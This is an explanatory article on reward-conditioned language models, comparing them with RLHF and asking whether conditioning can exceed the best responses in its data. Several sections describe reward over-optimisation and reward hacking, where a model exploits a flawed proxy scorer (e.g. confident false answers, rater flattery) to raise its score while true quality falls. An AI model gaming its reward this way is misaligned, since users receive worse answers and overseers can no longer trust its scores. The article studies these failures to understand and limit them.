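# Whether reward-conditioned language models can exceed the best responses in their training data

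## Training a language model on reward labels

Reward conditioning trains a language model on responses of varying quality, each labelled with how good it is. After training, a user includes a high label in the input, and the model generates a response to match. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers disagree about whether a reward-conditioned model can exceed the best responses in its training data. Some think it can at best imitate them, while reinforcement learning can improve on them.

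A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. To generate text, it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The user's text is the prompt, x, and the model's reply is the response, y. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

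A reward is a number that measures how good a response is. Sometimes a simple program can compute it, for example by giving an answer to a maths problem 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. When quality depends on human judgement, developers often train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts how people would rate the response. The score used in training is a proxy reward, since it may differ from the quality people care about. For example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) scored Python code by counting its violations of a style guide, but code can follow a style guide and still not work.

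### Label, train, sample

Reward conditioning has three steps. The first is to collect and label responses. The responses come from a data policy, which may be an earlier model, a group of people or both. A reward source scores each response. The developer then turns the score into a label r and places the label in the input, usually before the response. The part of the input that carries the label is called the reward token, even when it is several words long.

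The second step is ordinary next-token prediction with the label in view. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the response given the prompt and the label:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})\right]$$

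Here D is the labelled dataset, π_θ(y | x, r) is the probability the model gives to response y, and y_t is the t-th token of y. Suppose the model gives the first token of a two-token response a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2. The response then has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3. If training raises the second token's probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.6.

In the third step a user chooses a target reward, normally a high one, puts the matching label in the input and samples.

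The loss does not favour high rewards. Training makes a terrible response more probable under its low label in the same way that it makes an excellent response more probable under its high label. The preference for quality enters only at the third step, when somebody picks the label to condition on. A simpler method would discard the bad responses and train on the rest, but then the model would learn nothing from the discarded text.

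Models learn what the labels mean. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on responses paired with written feedback, then tested it on MATH500, a set of maths problems. The model solved 63.8% of the problems before this training. Afterwards it solved 68.5% when the input included a wholly positive judgement and 17.1% when it included a wholly negative one. Compared with the score before training, the positive judgement raised accuracy by about 5 points and the negative one lowered it by about 47, so most of the label's effect was to make the answers worse.

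### What a label looks like

Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and the response "Air scatters blue light more than red light." A developer who thinks this a good answer could label it in any of these formats (the labels are invented for illustration):

| Format | Label in the input | Response the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile token | r₅, a token reserved for the top fifth of responses by reward | Air scatters blue light more than red light. |
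| Numeric score | helpfulness 4, correctness 4, verbosity 1 | Air scatters blue light more than red light. |
| Verbal judgement | Correct and clear, with no wasted words. | Air scatters blue light more than red light. |

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced quantile tokens in a method that repeats a cycle of sampling, labelling and training. The method sorts the responses by reward, divides them into equal groups and gives each group its own token. These labels are relative, so r₅ marks the best fifth of one particular pool, however good or bad that pool is, and there is no r₆ for requesting better responses. Korbak and colleagues used a coarser version, with one token for text whose reward reached a threshold and another for all other text.

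In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used the ratings to train a model that predicts such scores, labelled a larger set of conversations with it, and then trained a language model on the labelled text. When sampling, they set nearly every attribute to 4, but creativity, humour and toxicity to 0. Separate scores distinguish qualities that a single reward would combine, but the user has to know which combination of scores to ask for.

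Verbal judgements keep more information than numerical rewards. Luo and colleagues give the example of two critiques, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos, which might both become a reward of 0.8. But a model that takes in whole critiques may also learn to follow mistaken ones, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from written feedback.

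In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) put a bad answer and a good answer in one training sequence, each preceded by a word or phrase rating it, so the model could use the contrast between them. They computed the loss only on the answers, because training the model to predict those ratings made its generation worse.

### Where the idea came from

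The method began in reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots, where an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards along the way. Conventional algorithms often learn to predict the reward an action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input instead, as part of a command such as "get so much reward within so much time". Any past episode, even a poor one, can then serve as a correct example of how to fulfil some command. For instance, an episode that earned 7 points in 10 steps can be used to train the agent to earn 7 points in 10 steps.

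Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In its simplest form, the algorithm finds every recorded stretch of play that starts in the current state and earns the desired reward in the desired time, then counts how often each action came first. Most commands, which specify the desired reward and time, have no exact match in the records, so the researchers trained a neural network to generalize from the recorded examples. They suggest that an agent that has hit a ball a few times should be able to infer that a faster ball needs a harder hit. Schmidhuber expected the same sort of inference to let an agent exceed its own record when given commands for "even more reward within even less time".

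*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, to reward conditioning. It represented each episode as a sequence in which the total reward still to come precedes each state and action, and trained the model to predict the actions. At test time, the user sets a target total, and the program reduces the target by each reward received. A language model answering a single prompt doesn't need to track the remaining reward, because one reward covers the whole response. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach et al., 2021) named the wider family of methods "reinforcement learning via supervised learning" and gave its general loss. This loss has the same form as the one above, but any outcome can replace the reward, such as a place the agent should reach.

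Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace a parallel tradition in language modelling to work on controllable text, including CTRL, a 2019 model whose control codes marked where a text came from, such as a particular section of Reddit. Reward conditioning replaces the source label with a quality rating. Korbak and colleagues did this from the start of training, labelling each sentence or line of text. On one task, the average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

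Castillo and colleagues replaced the two quality tokens with 844 features describing the content of the upcoming text, and fed them to the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with high-reward and low-reward tokens, then applied reinforcement learning to it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward differently. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each sample according to its score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT,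 used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation for this stage. A model trained only to maximise the score may end up exploiting the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

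The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, often the same model before reinforcement learning. A larger β penalizes this movement more.

### Fixed data and fresh samples

RLHF differs from basic reward conditioning in its loss and in the source of its responses. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while in online training the model generates new responses and a reward source scores them. Chen and colleagues call the offline setting harder because the agent cannot explore and get feedback on what it finds. Online training does not require updating the reward model, but developers can retrain it on new human comparisons as the language model changes, an option that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes.

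The loss and the data source are separate choices. One-round conditioning applies the negative log-likelihood loss to a fixed dataset, while iterated conditioning applies the same loss to new responses that the model produces and a reward source labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes methods related to RLHF that learn directly from preference data without training a reward model.

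The choice of data can matter a good deal. Luo and colleagues first trained their model with one-round conditioning, which raised its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%. They then added an online stage with the same loss, which raised it to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for a reinforcement learning method that started from the same base model. The online stage also added more training, so fresh samples may not explain all of the gain. Wang and colleagues tried a similar step, retraining their model on its own best output, but dropped it because it improved the results so little.

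If RLHF outperforms one-round conditioning, the reason could be the policy gradient, the fresh samples or both, since one-round conditioning uses neither.

### The dispute

A supervised learner receives the right answer, whereas a reinforcement learner receives only a score for the answer it gave. Srivastava and colleagues quote Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich, who wrote in 2004 that "in general, there is no way" to turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised learning problem.

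In 2022, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks argued that agents trained on human data and conditioned on reward are capped at about the performance of top humans, because they imitate that data and will not find new strategies. For example, a model trained on recordings of people playing the video game Breakout plays like a typical human when given no label, and like a high-scoring human when given a high score in its input. Marks saw safety advantages in such imitation and wanted to keep them while raising the cap by also training the model on its own attempts. Marks acknowledged that on some tasks a Decision Transformer, given a target higher than any result in its training data, had outperformed the best of those results, but still expected a cap on nearly all tasks.

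Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, preferred conditioning to RLHF for the language models of that time. Conditioning preserves the variety of the training distribution, which is useful for getting several different answers to choose from, while RLHF tends to reduce it. Steiner also thought that requesting a high score that people still regularly achieve would exploit human raters' errors less than pushing for the maximum. Steiner granted that conditioning gives the model a harder problem to learn and tends to perform worse. For agents acting in the world, Steiner did not think the choice was clear.

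Steiner and Marks disagree less than they seem to. Steiner concedes that conditioning often does worse than RLHF, and Marks claims that it cannot do much better than its data. Either could be true without the other. Experiments that compare the two methods don't show whether conditioning can exceed its data. When Liu and colleagues had people compare summaries, the judges preferred those from Chain of Hindsight 45.3% of the time and those from RLHF 30.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. This favors conditioning, but the summaries from both methods could still have been worse than the best ones in the training set.

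Can a reward-conditioned language model give a better response than any it was trained on? If it can, what could reinforcement learning still add?

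## What counts as exceeding the best response

The answer depends on what "the best response" refers to. Take a prompt to which the data policy can give four responses, with made-up probabilities and rewards:

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.001 | 1.0 |

A developer draws 100 responses to this prompt from the data policy and labels them. Each draw has a one in a thousand chance of being D, so about 90% of the time none of the 100 is D (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). At least one is almost always C. The best labeled response is therefore usually C, even though the data policy can produce a better one.

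### Four thresholds

The easiest threshold to pass is the average reward in the data. This is the sum of each reward times its probability, which here is about 0.335. A model passes this threshold just by giving fewer As, and nobody in the dispute doubts that conditioning can achieve that. Marks's Breakout model does so when given a high score.

Exceeding the best response recorded for the same prompt is a harder test. In the example, that response is usually C, with a reward of 0.9, so the model has to produce D, which is probably not in its training data.

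Using the highest label anywhere in the dataset as the standard means comparing D with responses to other prompts too. If the best response to an easier prompt had a reward of 0.95, D would still exceed the highest label. If it had a reward of 1.0, D would not, despite beating every recorded response to its own prompt. This is common when rewards have a maximum. A maths dataset with even one correct answer already contains the maximum label of 1, so a model that solves a problem on which every recorded attempt failed has beaten the best recorded response to that problem, but not the highest label in the dataset. Comparing labels across prompts also assumes that they share a scale. The comparisons used to train a reward model usually fix only the differences between scores within a prompt, so 0.95 on one prompt may be no better than 0.9 on another.

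The last threshold is the best response in the data policy's support, which is D. To beat it, a model would need a fifth response that the data policy never gives. Language models give every token a probability above zero, so unless the developer cuts off improbable tokens when sampling, the support contains every response that fits within the length limit, and nothing can beat the best of those. A looser definition of support excludes any response that the data policy would need, say, a trillion samples to produce. The cut-off is arbitrary, but this definition is closer to what matters in practice.

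In a game where every episode is the same task, the best recorded result for the task is also the highest label in the dataset. A language model's dataset covers many prompts, so the best recorded response to a given prompt may have a lower label than the highest in the dataset. Marks put the cap at "the performance of top humans", which refers to the best that people do at a task rather than the highest label in a dataset. Marks accepted an exception for Decision Transformers that scored above everything in their training data, but those results come from settings where the two thresholds were the same.

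### One sample and many

Even without training, the data policy occasionally produces a response better than any in the data. If the first 100 samples missed D, the next 1,000 will probably include it. So "the model can produce a response better than any in the data" is a weak claim if one such response in a thousand is enough. A stronger claim is that the model's expected reward, its average over many samples, is above the threshold. But a model can meet this standard while rarely producing a better response. If it gave C 98% of the time and D 2% of the time, its expected reward would be 0.902, slightly above C's 0.9, though nearly all its responses would only match the best in the data.

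The number of samples can also decide the result. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Applied to the untrained data policy in the example, it gives:

| Samples drawn (n) | Chance that at least one is D | Expected reward of the best sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.335 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.768 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.908 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.963 |

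With 100 samples, the data policy's expected best reward is already above C's. Comparing the best of 1,000 samples from a newly trained model with the best of 100 recorded samples would therefore show an improvement even if the training had done nothing. Comparing one sample from the new model with the best of 100 recorded samples would put the new model at a disadvantage. A fair test compares the best of the same number of samples from each side, or the average reward of a single sample from each. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used up to 8,192 samples per prompt but measured every gain relative to the average reward of a single sample.

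Best-of-n also needs a way to pick the best sample. Extra samples do no harm if a program can check the answers, but if the scorer makes mistakes, a larger n makes the top-scoring sample more likely to be one the scorer overrates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains this problem for models that control robots.

### A higher score and a better response

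So far the reward has measured quality. Suppose instead that it is a proxy reward that scores A, B and C correctly but overrates D, which might be a confident, well-formatted answer that is false and has a true quality of 0.3. As n grows, best-of-n sampling first raises expected quality, from 0.334 with one sample to 0.757 with 16 and 0.841 with 100, and then lowers it, to 0.521 with 1,000. The expected score rises throughout. A model that learned to produce D instead of C would exceed C's score but give worse answers.

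*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three responses. Two have a probability of 0.49 each, and the third has a probability of 0.02. The third has the lowest true quality but the highest proxy reward. The proxy reward ranks the two common responses correctly, so anyone checking it against typical outputs would find it sound. The error shows up only when optimisation makes the rare response common.

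An imperfect proxy need not cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that gives every response the same number of extra points still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no damage. A proxy does damage when its errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more probable.

### Over-optimisation in practice

Declines of this kind are common and are called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made early measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and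 evaluated the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n, the gold score, counted from the original model's average, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results at up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not help in their setting, beyond stopping the process earlier.

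The experiments did not test reward conditioning. But the decline also occurs with best-of-n, which never changes the model's parameters, so policy gradients cannot be the whole cause. Selecting for a high score is enough to cause the decline, and conditioning on a high label also selects for a high score.

Aouad and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They wanted to know how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory treats the true quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons in the data, a divergence of at most K from the original model, and a fraction p of all responses relevant to any one prompt, the expected gain in quality is at most

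$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term in the minimum limits how far the model moves, and the second limits what anyone could know about which way to move it. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others, so the model can at most pick the best of the relevant responses the data cover. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which grows very slowly with m. Once K passes the second term, moving the model further cannot improve quality in this theory, though it can still raise the score. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed √(log M), which rises by about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data.

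A similar decline appears when a language model does the scoring. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used reinforcement learning to train models to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria checked by a weaker judge model. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the same answers. On medical questions, the stronger judge's grade for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's grade fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Strictness alone would not explain these declines, because it would lower the whole curve by the same amount. Scoring each step on a random half of the criteria reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points.

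None of these three studies used people as the final judge, so strictly they show only that a weaker scorer and a stronger one increasingly disagree. This worries me less because the optimised responses often do not look good to a reader. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes models that become repetitive or excessively cautious after long optimisation. It also reports that the responses that exploit the reward model are outliers, far from what the language model produced before reinforcement learning. D in the example is an outlier of this sort.

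Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

A score above a threshold is ambiguous as evidence of exceeding the data until somebody checks the responses by other means. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) report that reinforcement learning scored above the reference optimum on some molecule-design tasks by producing molecules very unlike the training set, but they could not say whether this was legitimate optimisation or reward hacking. A lower score can be ambiguous too, since Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditioned model matched reinforcement learning on accuracy while earning lower scores from the reward model.

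### Why a limit might be welcome

If the highest-scoring responses are often exploits, a method that stays near the data has an advantage. Marks compares two ways of getting a picture of a cat. One is to adjust an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat, which produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur. The other is to prompt a model trained on captioned pictures for one captioned "cat", which produces a normal cat. Conditioning on reward resembles the second method, because the model is prompted for a normal response that also scores well.

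*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the post where Marks makes this comparison, adds that human data reflect values missing from the reward. If the people who recorded the data never knocked over a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to knock one over, whether or not the reward penalizes it. The same goes for deception and tampering with the reward. Marks presents these points as suggestive sketches.

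Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, is a more exact form of this idea. A quantilizer takes a distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the main guarantee, which is that the expected harm from relying on the top 10% is at most 10 times the expected harm from relying on the original distribution. The bound holds because keeping a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. It also covers harms that nobody thought to include in the score.

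Marks suggests conditioning on a reward at, say, the 95th percentile of those seen so far, and regards this as a way to build a quantilizer. Here is what an ideal quantilizer would do in the running example, where D scores 1.0 but has a true quality of 0.3:

| Share of responses kept | Probability of D | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.335 | 0.334 |
| Top 20% | 0.5% | 0.676 | 0.672 |
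| Top 5% | 2% | 0.902 | 0.888 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 0.910 | 0.840 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.300 |

Asking for the top 5% gets most of the available benefit and rarely produces the exploit, while asking for the top 0.1% produces it every time and gives a result worse than an average response. This is Steiner's argument for requesting a score that people still regularly reach. It also illustrates Steiner's caveat that conditioning still exploits the raters to some extent, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme. Steiner attributes the problem to the highest-scoring behaviour itself, regardless of the method used to find it.

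How quickly things go wrong depends on the scorer's errors. Write the score as V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error. If both follow normal distributions with equal variance, then by a formula that Gao and colleagues give, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, however high the request. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a much worse result for heavy-tailed errors, meaning roughly that huge errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. If the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, then

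$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[V \mid X+V \ge t\right] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the requested minimum score t rises, the expected quality falls back to the average of the unconditioned distribution. At extreme scores, nearly every response that qualifies does so because of a large error.

The experimental evidence for quantilization is mixed. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested it on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers achieved better true performance than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations only with the robot, and only when they imitated the top 1%. Carey notes that a real quantilizer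 sees just a sample of the distribution and imitates it imperfectly. In the running example, the 100 recorded responses would usually not include D, so a quantilizer trained on them would have no D to imitate, whether D is an exploit or the best answer.

The guarantee also depends on the distribution the quantilizer starts from. If people often flatter the raters, a quantilizer that starts from their behaviour can flatter up to 1/q times as often. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly. A tenfold increase in risk at each of ten choices could multiply into a ten-billion-fold increase. A label for a whole response counts as one choice, whereas an agent that acts for days makes many choices.

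## The argument that conditioning can only imitate

Marks's cap rests on an intuition: a model trained to imitate will imitate. The intuition also has a more exact form, with four steps.

1. Training lowers a loss that is smallest when the model matches its data. Given a prompt x and a high label, a perfectly trained model therefore produces each response y as often as y occurs among the high-labelled responses to x. Call this probability P(y | x, high).
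2. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x, high) = P(y | x) · P(high | x, y) / P(high | x). Here P(y | x) is the data policy's probability for the response, P(high | x, y) is the chance that the response gets a high label, and P(high | x) is the share of all responses to the prompt that get one.
3. Zero times anything is zero, so a response outside the data policy's support has no probability under the model either.
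4. The model can therefore produce only responses in the support, and neither its best response nor its average can beat the best of those.

Step 1 follows from a standard identity, which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, uses to analyse several ways of training language models. Write P for the distribution of high-labelled responses and π for the model's distribution. The average loss is then

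$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[-\log \pi(y)\right] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$$

H(P) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The KL term is zero when the model matches the data and positive otherwise, so the loss has its minimum at π = P.

### One round on the running example

Suppose the high label marks the top fifth of the data policy's responses. C and D together make up 5% of responses, and all of them get the label. The other 15% comes from B, which makes up 25% of responses, so 60% of the Bs, chosen at random, also get the label.

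| Response | Reward | P(y given x) | P(high given x, y) | P(y given x, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.049 | 1 | 0.245 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.005 |

One round of conditioning roughly doubles the average reward, from the data policy's 0.335 to about 0.68, but this is still well below the reward of C.

The loss would penalise a model for doing better than this. A model that, given the high label, produced B 25% of the time, C 70% and D 5% would have an average reward of 0.83. But its loss on the labelled data would be about 1.14, compared with 0.59 for the model that matches the last column, so further training would lower its average reward.

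A narrower label raises the average further. If the developer labels responses with their exact rewards and the user asks for 1.0, the ideal model gives D every time. So under this argument, the cap is D, the best supported response, rather than C, which is usually the best recorded one.

Step 3 rarely applies literally, because language models give every token some probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. By Bayes' rule, conditioning multiplies a response's probability by at most 1/P(high | x), because P(high | x, y) is at most 1. The same limit applies to quantilization. A top-fifth label can make D at most five times as likely. To get D half the time, the label would have to cover no more than 0.2% of responses. A response with a probability of one in a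 trillion will still almost never appear under a label for the top 1%.

A language model has to apply this reweighting one token at a time. For each candidate token, it multiplies the data policy's probability by the chance of a high label after adding the token, divided by the chance before adding it. Over the whole response, the intermediate factors cancel and leave the formula in step 2. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows why this works for text. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so a model that copies the token choices in successful responses also reproduces those responses. In an unpredictable environment, an agent that copies the actions from successful episodes may fail, because those episodes may have succeeded partly by luck.

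### A guarantee, with conditions

The same reasoning can show that conditioning succeeds. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a theorem about agents that act for H steps, earn between 0 and 1 at each step and condition on a target for the total. The total is called the return. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfectly fitted model and three further conditions:

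- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the data policy achieves exactly the target return with a probability of at least α.
- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the reward or the next state differs from its usual value with a probability of at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by each reward the agent receives, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

The agent's average return J then falls short of the average target f by a limited amount:

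$$\mathbb{E}[f] - J \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

A response to one prompt counts as a single step, so H is 1 and the consistency condition imposes no constraint. If the reward is also noiseless, ε is 0 and so is the right-hand side. The model then achieves any target that the data policy achieves, however rarely. In the running example, α is only 0.001 for a target of 1.0, yet the model gives D every time.

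Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that conditioning is optimal if the target is the best achievable return and there is no noise. The coverage condition limits this result, because the data policy must already achieve that return some of the time. For a target it never achieves, α is 0, and the theorem doesn't establish whether conditioning will succeed or fail.

Label noise matters most for rare targets. If 1% of labels are wrong, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.07 for a target that a fifth of responses reach, but about 10 for a target that one response in a thousand reaches. A bound of 10 guarantees nothing when the maximum reward is 1.

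One of the paper's examples shows that the bound reflects a real shortfall. An agent chooses once between two actions. The good action gives 1 point with probability 1 − ε and otherwise 0, but the data policy takes it only a fraction ε of the time. The bad action gives 1 point with probability ε and otherwise 0, and the data policy takes it the rest of the time. Each action produces a recorded success with probability ε(1 − ε), so a model conditioned on success chooses each half the time. With ε at 0.01, the conditioned model averages 0.5 points, which is about 25 times the data policy's average of 0.02 but only about half of the good action's 0.99. Changing the target doesn't fix this, because the only other possible target is 0.

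### When good sequences are too rare to record

Any coverage above zero is enough with unlimited data, but a finite dataset may contain none of the responses the model could learn from. This problem can grow exponentially with sequence length.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a task in a deterministic environment. An agent first chooses between two branches. On the better branch, a rewarding action earns 1 point, but the data policy takes it only one time in ten. On the poorer branch, a rewarding action earns half a point, and the data policy takes it half the time. On either branch, the first unrewarding action ends the scoring.

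To reach a total of k points, the data policy needs k rewarding actions in a row on the better branch or 2k in a row on the poorer one. The probabilities are proportional to 0.1^k and 0.25^k, respectively. For a total of 3 points, about 16 recorded sequences come from the poorer branch for every one from the better branch, so a model conditioned on 3 points will usually choose the poorer branch. A somewhat higher target makes the imbalance worse. The model prefers the better branch only when the target is above H/2, which the poorer branch cannot reach. But the data policy reaches such a total with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), which is less than one sequence in ten billion for a task of 20 steps.

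Dynamic programming avoids this problem. This family of reinforcement learning methods estimates the value of each action from single steps and then chains the estimates together, so the data must contain each good step but not a whole sequence of them. Joining good parts of different sequences is called stitching, and whether conditioning can also do it depends on how the model generalises.

Correct long pieces of reasoning can be scarce in the same way. Suppose a solution needs n steps and the data policy gets each step right 80% of the time, independently. About one in nine 10-step solutions would be correct throughout, but only about one in 70,000 50-step solutions would be. Many datasets would therefore contain plenty of correct steps but no correct 50-step solution.

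The researchers also tested the effect with neural networks. They recorded a point moving randomly around a flat space, with a drift towards one corner. The goal was in the centre, and they compared several reward schemes. In one, the point earned reward at the goal but lost it in a surrounding ring. Almost any random path to the goal spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so the data contained few sequences with a positive total, if any. Models conditioned on return never learned to earn a positive total. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, even poor sequences gave the model many different totals to compare, and the same methods did well, though not as well as the best dynamic programming method.

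### Lucky labels

So far a rare high label has at least pointed to a good response. With noisy labels it may point to a bad one.

Suppose raters always give response P a score of 0.8. They give response Q a score of 1.0 a fifth of the time and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.28. Every response labelled 1.0 is then a Q, so a model conditioned on 1.0 always gives Q. If the data policy gives P and Q equally often, its average reward is 0.54, and conditioning on the highest label lowers that to 0.28. Conditioning on 0.8 would give P every time.

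More data doesn't help, because the model has learned the conditional distribution correctly. Q is the only response that ever gets 1.0. The mistake is conditioning on a score of 1.0 when the user wants the response with the highest average score.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a small gambling task. One action always earns 1 point. The data policy chooses it a third of the time and otherwise takes one of two gambles. One gamble sometimes earns 1 point too, but loses 2.5 points on average. Of the episodes that earned exactly 1 point, a third came from that gamble. An ideal model conditioned on 1 point therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could earn 1 point every time. In the experiment, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 even with the target score that worked best.

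Their remedy groups the recorded sequences so that a sequence's group is independent of luck, then labels each sequence with its group's average return. This solved the gambling task. It also beat conditioning on raw returns by 0.99 to 0.80 on Connect Four against a random opponent and by 0.81 to 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048, where 1 is the maximum score.

A written response involves less luck than a gamble, but the people rating it may disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists agreement rates from three projects that trained language models on human feedback. Annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another, and with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Luck also affects the outcome when the model talks to a user or searches the web, because it does not control the user's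 replies or the search results.

Averaging several ratings per response is a simple defence. Q outscores P 20% of the time with one rating, but only about 0.7% of the time with the average of five independent ratings. A model conditioned on the very highest average would still pick Q, but that label would be very rare.

Russo analyses another defence, which turns each reward between 0 and 1 into a random pass or fail label, with the reward as the probability of a pass. Conditioning on a pass then multiplies each response's probability by an amount proportional to its average reward. In the example, the conditioned model gives P 74% of the time, and the average reward rises from 0.54 to 0.67. Russo proves that exact conditioning on these labels never lowers the average reward.

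This is compatible with the warning in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) that imitating recorded outcomes does not necessarily improve a policy. Russo attributes such failures to a mismatch between the outcome the model conditions on and the one people want. Even when the two match, conditioning may barely change the model. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success raises the average success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

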